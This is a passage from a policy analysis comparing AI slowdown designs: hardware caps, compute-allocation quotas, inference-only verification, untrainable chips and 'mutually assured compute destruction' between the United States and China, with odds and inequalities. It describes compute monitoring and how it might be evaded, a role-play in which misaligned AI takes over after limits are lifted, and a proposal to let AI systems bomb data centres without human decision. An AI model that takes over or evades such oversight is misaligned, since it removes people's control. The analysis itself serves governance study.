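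Safety research would face the same shortage. Researchers need chips to test models, study how they work and run AI assistants, and under a uniform cap they would have to compete with paying customers. Regulators could reserve some chips for safety research, but would then have to distinguish it from work that makes models more capable, and a developer could describe many experiments as either. The shortage would also give developers a strong reason to look for more efficient algorithms, the kind of progress that spreads most easily.

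In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues list further drawbacks of their draft agreement. Verification might leak sensitive information, some of its powers could help authoritarian governments, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. They think the alternative is more dangerous than these drawbacks taken together, but losing the lead could decide whether an American government signs.

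A hardware freeze would preserve one part of that lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 and China about 15%. In Davidson's figures for Plan A, the United States starts with 80% of compute and China with 8%. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%, so the American advantage falls from tenfold to less than twofold. Plan A also makes algorithms public. Davidson fears that if the deal then broke down, China would be much better placed to win a race.

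China has the opposite incentive. *Introducing Plan A* argues that Chinese leaders might accept a deal partly because an enforced tie is better than the race they are losing, but a freeze at today's shares would keep them behind. Negotiators could instead freeze the world total and raise China's share by giving it more of the replacement chips. If chips last five years, a fifth of the fleet would need replacing each year, so shares could change considerably within a few years. The United States would then have to accept a smaller fleet, which Americans may find harder to support than letting China catch up while everyone grows.

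### One author's odds

The Plan A author who estimated the leaks has also given rough odds of a "great future" under different policies. These odds are personal judgements, but they show how much someone who takes the overhang seriously thinks a slowdown would help.

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Plan A, carried out well for ten years | 95% |
| Ten years of harsh, uniform compute caps with no exemption for safety research | 50% |
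| No slowdown | 20% |

The author attributes much of the difference between the first two to what happens during the slowdown. Under Plan A, researchers get capable AI assistants, study the kinds of system that matter and can choose safer designs. Uniform caps also provide time, but less of each of these benefits. The author warns that a badly run slowdown could make things worse by using up political support or leaving more chips for a later race, but still expects even a crude slowdown to be better than none.

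The odds don't directly measure the value of a hardware cap. The author left open whether the uniform caps would limit chips or only their use, and the 95% applies to ten years in which Plan A goes well. A fairer comparison has to include the chance that an agreement fails. If p is the chance of failure, W the chance of a great future when the agreement holds and B the chance after it fails, then

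overall chance = (1 − p) × W + p × B

A pessimistic view of the overhang might assume that the collapse of Plan A leaves no chance of a great future, while the collapse of uniform caps returns the world to the 20% chance it would have had without a slowdown. If each agreement has a 50% chance of failing, Plan A still gives the better chance of a great future, at 47.5% to 35%. Uniform caps do better only if Plan A's chance of failure exceeds 63%, or if the caps are much more likely to last. Plan A remains better than no slowdown until its chance of failure reaches 79%.

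Others close to the plan are less optimistic. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. Using the implied 85% instead of 95% reduces Plan A's overall chance to 42.5%, still above the figure for uniform caps.

The comparison is closer if the hardware cap is well managed, with chips set aside for safety research and a controlled pace for software, as Davidson wants. With the original 95% for Plan A and the same pessimistic assumptions, the hardware cap would match Plan A if it gave a 75% chance of a great future when it held. If there were still a 10% chance of a great future after Plan A collapsed, that 75% would have to be 85%. The case for limiting chips depends as much on how well researchers could do alignment work with a fixed number of chips as on how dangerous the unused chips would be.

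## Proposals that keep the chips but restrict their use

Governments that let companies keep buying chips need a way to stop them from turning the whole stock to AI development at once. Proposals include quotas for how a company uses its computing power, equipment that restricts chips to inference, and an arrangement that lets rival countries destroy each other's data centres. The table compares how large a reserve each would leave, how fast someone could use it, and who would have to intervene. The times are estimates based on judgement.

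| Design | Reserve left in place | Time to release it | Who must act to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas for computing power | All the company's chips | Days or weeks for research chips, longer for those serving customers | The company's own government |
| Monitoring that allows only inference | All monitored chips | Weeks to more than a year, depending on the network | Inspectors, then governments |
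| Chips that can't train | Only the chips that still can | Years, because companies would need new hardware | Nobody, once the chips are in place |
| Mutual power to destroy data centres | Everything, until somebody destroys it | Immediate | A rival government, within days |

### Quotas for computing power

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed quotas for American AI companies, to begin around the time AI can fully automate software engineering. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Unlike a cap on training-compute growth, the quotas would limit the compute available for experiments and automated researchers as well as for training runs.

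Auditors with the same access as employees would check how the company used its chips. They would confirm that it had published its code and results, apart from approved exceptions, and wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety, which the AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find very difficult. A company that used the compute reserved for safety to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum share reserved for safety would start at about 5% and rise to 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

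In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that the leading companies use maybe half of their compute for R&D and training. If a floor had held that share to 5% and then ended, the share would rise to 50%, a tenfold increase without any new chips. Much of this could happen almost at once, because the chips assigned to safety already run research software and serve no customers. Moving them alone would raise the capabilities share to 30%. To reach 50%, the company would have to reassign two-sevenths of the chips that serve customers.

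At the end of 2025, 5% of OpenAI's chips came to about 87,000 H100-equivalents, so even at the floor OpenAI would have had enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

Some safety research would improve capabilities too. The AI Futures Project assumes this would add the equivalent of another 5% of compute, which reduces the jump on release to fivefold but also means the floor slows AI less. Kokotajlo has suggested a milder rule, with 80% of compute for customers and 20% for R&D and training. In an example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. The slowdowns in the table come from the AI Futures Project's formula for a permanent loss of R&D compute, with the same illustrative β of 1.7.

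| Rule | Capabilities share, before and under the rule | Slowdown while it holds | Jump in R&D compute when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's floors | 50% → 5% | 6× | 10× |
| The same, counting gains from safety research | 50% → 10% | 3.5× | 5× |
| Dean and Larsen's example | 66% → 20% | 2.5× | 3.3× |
| Kokotajlo's 80/20 rule | 50% → 20% | 2× | 2.5× |

Kokotajlo guessed that the 80/20 rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%, and the formula's result matches the upper end of that range. A stricter floor would slow progress more but also make the jump bigger.

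### Short domestic slowdowns and long international ones

The tenfold jump only restores the share of chips that the company would have been using without the rule, so it is less alarming than it looks. Takeoff is faster than it would have been without the rule only to the extent that the company's fleet has grown during the slowdown, and that growth depends on how long the slowdown lasts.

The AI Futures Project thinks an American slowdown could last about a year. It estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. An international agreement could make a slowdown last years or even decades. Spare compute and a plan for destroying it therefore matter much more under an international agreement.

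The fleet figures support this. After one year of 2.5-fold growth, a takeoff would be about 1.9 times as fast by Davidson's rule, so one that would have lasted a year would take a little over six months. It would still end about half a year later than without the slowdown. After five years, the takeoff would be 25 times as fast, or ten times as fast if spending on chips levelled off after two years.

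Floors also become less effective over time because they limit the percentage of compute spent on capabilities R&D, not the amount. If a company's fleet grows tenfold, 5% of it is as much compute as 50% of today's. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a company would reach that size in two and a half years without breaking the rule. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, and at that pace it would take about 20 months. The AI Futures Project wants regulators to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the floors, which would solve the problem if regulators were willing to keep tightening them. By the third year, though, they would have to cut the capabilities share to around half a percent to hold R&D compute where it was when the rule began.

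The AI Futures Project also notes that a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time late in takeoff, when the danger is greater and the systems are more useful for safety research.

### Checking how companies use their chips

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that, as a first step, companies regularly report how they divide their compute and outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every rule for pacing AI, short of turning the chips off, depends on these verified reports. Even a rule that delays the use of new models inside a company needs them, because somebody has to know how the company is using all its chips.

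Under Dean and Larsen's version, companies would log each job and the chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error would be tolerable for a 20% allowance but not for a 5% one, since a company that reported using 5% could have used 11%. This is a good reason to begin with a looser floor.

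Governments that distrust each other would need to know more than the percentages. The June 2026 essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the split between training and inference reveals too little about what a rival is developing. The floors suit a single country better, because its government can also protect whistleblowers and punish companies that lie.

A government that had made no preparations could set the customer floor at 100%, which amounts to a pause. Companies would have to leave any chips not serving customers idle. They could still make inference more efficient, and might generate training data to use later. When the pause ended, they would have half their chips back for R&D, along with better software and some of the next model's data.

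The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional version, in which compute would move from automated AI research to inference and new applications only after that research passed a threshold for severe risk. This would avoid an unnecessary slowdown, but it would work only if regulators noticed in time that the threshold had been passed.

Kokotajlo has seen a cruder rule fail in role-playing exercises. In about ten of them, the players assumed from the start that the United States and China wanted a deal like Plan A. In one, they sharply restricted compute for AI development but couldn't see what developers did with the compute they were still allowed. Alignment research made little progress for several years. A new American administration then lifted the limits, companies went very quickly to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls something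 like this happening roughly twice. Critics of growth caps fear exactly this sequence, though the games can't show how likely it is because the players decide much of the outcome themselves.

### Hardware for inference only

Regulators could restrict particular chips to running finished models instead of limiting a company's overall percentages. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, uses the term "inference-only verification" for methods of showing that monitored chips do nothing but run permitted models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on a data centre's network record the data passing through it. Other computers, isolated from outside networks, repeat a random sample of the work to check that it matches the records.

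A working system would rule out ordinary training on the chips it covers. It would also rule out most reinforcement learning, since every update creates a model that nobody has approved. But automated researchers run on inference, so an approved model could keep inventing algorithms unless the rules also limited what people used it for. The proposed system is meant to be able to check how models are used.

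A growth cap would need more than inference-only checks because it allows some training. Inspectors would have to confirm that each run stayed below the limit, which Lui considers harder than confirming that no training is taking place. Regulators could combine the two by restricting most chips to inference and closely monitoring a smaller research fleet. Lui favours continued work on inference-only checks but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them.

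The equipment for verifying AI workloads isn't ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification would let them reopen. *Introducing Plan A* estimated in July that the technology needed another one or two years. Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

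Monitoring gives other governments warning, but it does not reduce the stock of chips. If a country expelled the inspectors, its chips could train models as well as before, and other governments would have to respond before it finished converting its data centres to training.

Chips that physically can't train are much harder to convert. A new government couldn't turn a chip like the HC1, which has a single model built in, into a training chip. But to keep the training reserve from growing under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, most of the fleet would have to consist of such chips. If the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year for five years, at most about a tenth of it could be able to train without the gap exceeding today's.

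Regulators could get close to this by restricting only new chips, because today's chips would make up only about 1% of the computing power by then. Customers would lose some flexibility. A chip with one model built in becomes obsolete when they want a better model. A programmable inference chip avoids that problem but could also run automated researchers or generate attempts for reinforcement learning. One Plan A author thinks chips with a built-in model could be useful in an international deal, because countries could keep large numbers of chips that run only a safe model, even after a breakdown in which they lost most of their other hardware.

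### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A allows the biggest reserve of any of these proposals and has the most drastic method of removing it, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began, so that both return to roughly the computing power they had before. Friedman points out that Plan A gives itself only a 3–15% chance of happening.

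The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The new chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country and would stop working without them. Kokotajlo would use both methods because some politicians distrust a technical switch and others dislike building abroad. He doesn't insist on Canada or Mongolia and expects several countries would accept the data centres in return for money or influence over AI.

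The locations are meant to keep a breakdown from becoming a war. A Chinese missile strike on data centres outside Washington could easily start one. If Chinese forces moved to seize a site in Mongolia instead, Kokotajlo expects the Americans there to destroy their own chips before leaving. One of his co-authors worries that at more distant sites the two sides might fight over the chips, or decide that destroying them wasn't worth the trouble.

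Each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, in proportion to its stock before the deal. Davidson points out in his essay for Forethought that if both sides carried out their threats in 2040, China's chip stock would fall from more than half the size of America's back to a tenth.

Removing the reserve would require destroying almost all the chips. If 1% of the compute in Davidson's 2040 stockpile survived, compute would still have increased a hundredfold since the deal began, enough to make takeoff 25 times as fast. Holding the increase to tenfold would mean destroying all but one chip in a thousand. In 2033, when the stock is only a hundred times its starting size, one chip in ten could survive under the same limit.

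### Detection, destruction and the will to act

Davidson doubts that a rival would notice a violation in time. If takeoff lasted only a day or so, detection within several days would come too late. Even a partly finished takeoff could leave the violator with better models and algorithms, giving it a head start in rebuilding. He suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against helping anyone attack the verification system.

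Kokotajlo's answer, in Plan A, is for research data centres to publish logs of their activity in real time, which rival companies and foreign governments would read. Monthly inspectors might miss something or accept a misleading explanation, while competitors would have the expertise and motive to object. This is a good answer for violations that show up in the logs. It also helps that some research steps take time however many chips there are. If those steps stretched a 2040 takeoff to five weeks, a warning after three days would still be useful.

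The chips must also be destroyed quickly, and Davidson worries that the violator could prevent this by sending troops to defend its data centres or by disabling the shutdown mechanism beforehand. He would forbid countries to keep forces near their own sites. A third major AI power would complicate the arrangement. If some of Europe's data centres were within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, the United States could no longer stop a European takeoff alone and would have to trust China to do its part.

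Kokotajlo's combination of switches and foreign sites would help if either failed. He expects difficult negotiations over who should have the power to destroy compute. The major powers would need it to enforce the deal, host countries would gain some automatically, and nobody would want North Korea to have it. He thinks disagreement over this could plausibly prevent a good deal.

Davidson is most concerned that governments with the power to destroy the chips would choose not to do so. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the United States from attacking Russia, but with data centres it would discourage the country that is supposed to enforce the deal. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American sites and lose its own in retaliation, or join the race and keep its sites. Enforcement would also leave China further behind in computing power.

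Plan A would let the rival destroy a violator's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because a violator with working factories and robots could soon replace its chips. By the late 2030s, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to loosen export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects far stronger pressure against destroying whole industries.

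A simple inequality connects the three objections. Let p be the chance that the rival's takeoff would end in disaster, L the loss if it did, e the chance that destroying the chips would prevent it, and C the cost of losing one's own compute. A government that weighed only these would act if

e × p × L > C

Suppose that C is 30% of L and that e, the chance that destruction works, is three in four. The government should then act if it puts the risk of disaster above 40%. If slow detection reduces e to one half, the threshold rises to 60%. If C also rises to half of L, no estimate of the risk is high enough to justify acting. These numbers are invented, but over a long deal C is likely to rise as more of the economy runs on AI, and e is likely to fall as faster takeoffs leave less time to respond.

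Kokotajlo replies that the cost is meant to be high, so that countries destroy compute only as a last resort and handle lesser disputes with tariffs and ordinary diplomacy. For example, a Chinese company might develop a method that lets AI systems keep learning as they work, and American officials might find it dangerous when Chinese regulators don't. If the Americans weren't frightened enough to give up their own data centres, they would have to bargain.

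Kokotajlo accepts that this could go wrong. In his example, a new president supports AI, companies have made real progress on alignment, and the United States decides to go ahead with superintelligence. Other countries think it will probably be safe and are unwilling to destroy the data centres. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present course, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and the other governments would have judged the danger to be fairly low. That is a fair reason to prefer Plan A to no deal, but it doesn't show that Plan A is better than a deal under which nobody builds the chips, which is the comparison Davidson makes. Kokotajlo calls that alternative very reasonable.

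The forum critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would watch and threaten each other, but has no procedure for deciding what AI developers may do. It also warns that a country could use its power over compute for other purposes. If China's economy relied less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips in a dispute unrelated to takeoff. The prospect of heavy losses deters this only if both sides would suffer them.

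To prevent hesitation, Davidson proposes that, as the reserve grew, governments would authorise highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wipe out much of both economies before anyone had time to check it. The deal is also meant to give governments time to learn whether they can trust AI, yet they would have to trust it with this decision before they had found out.
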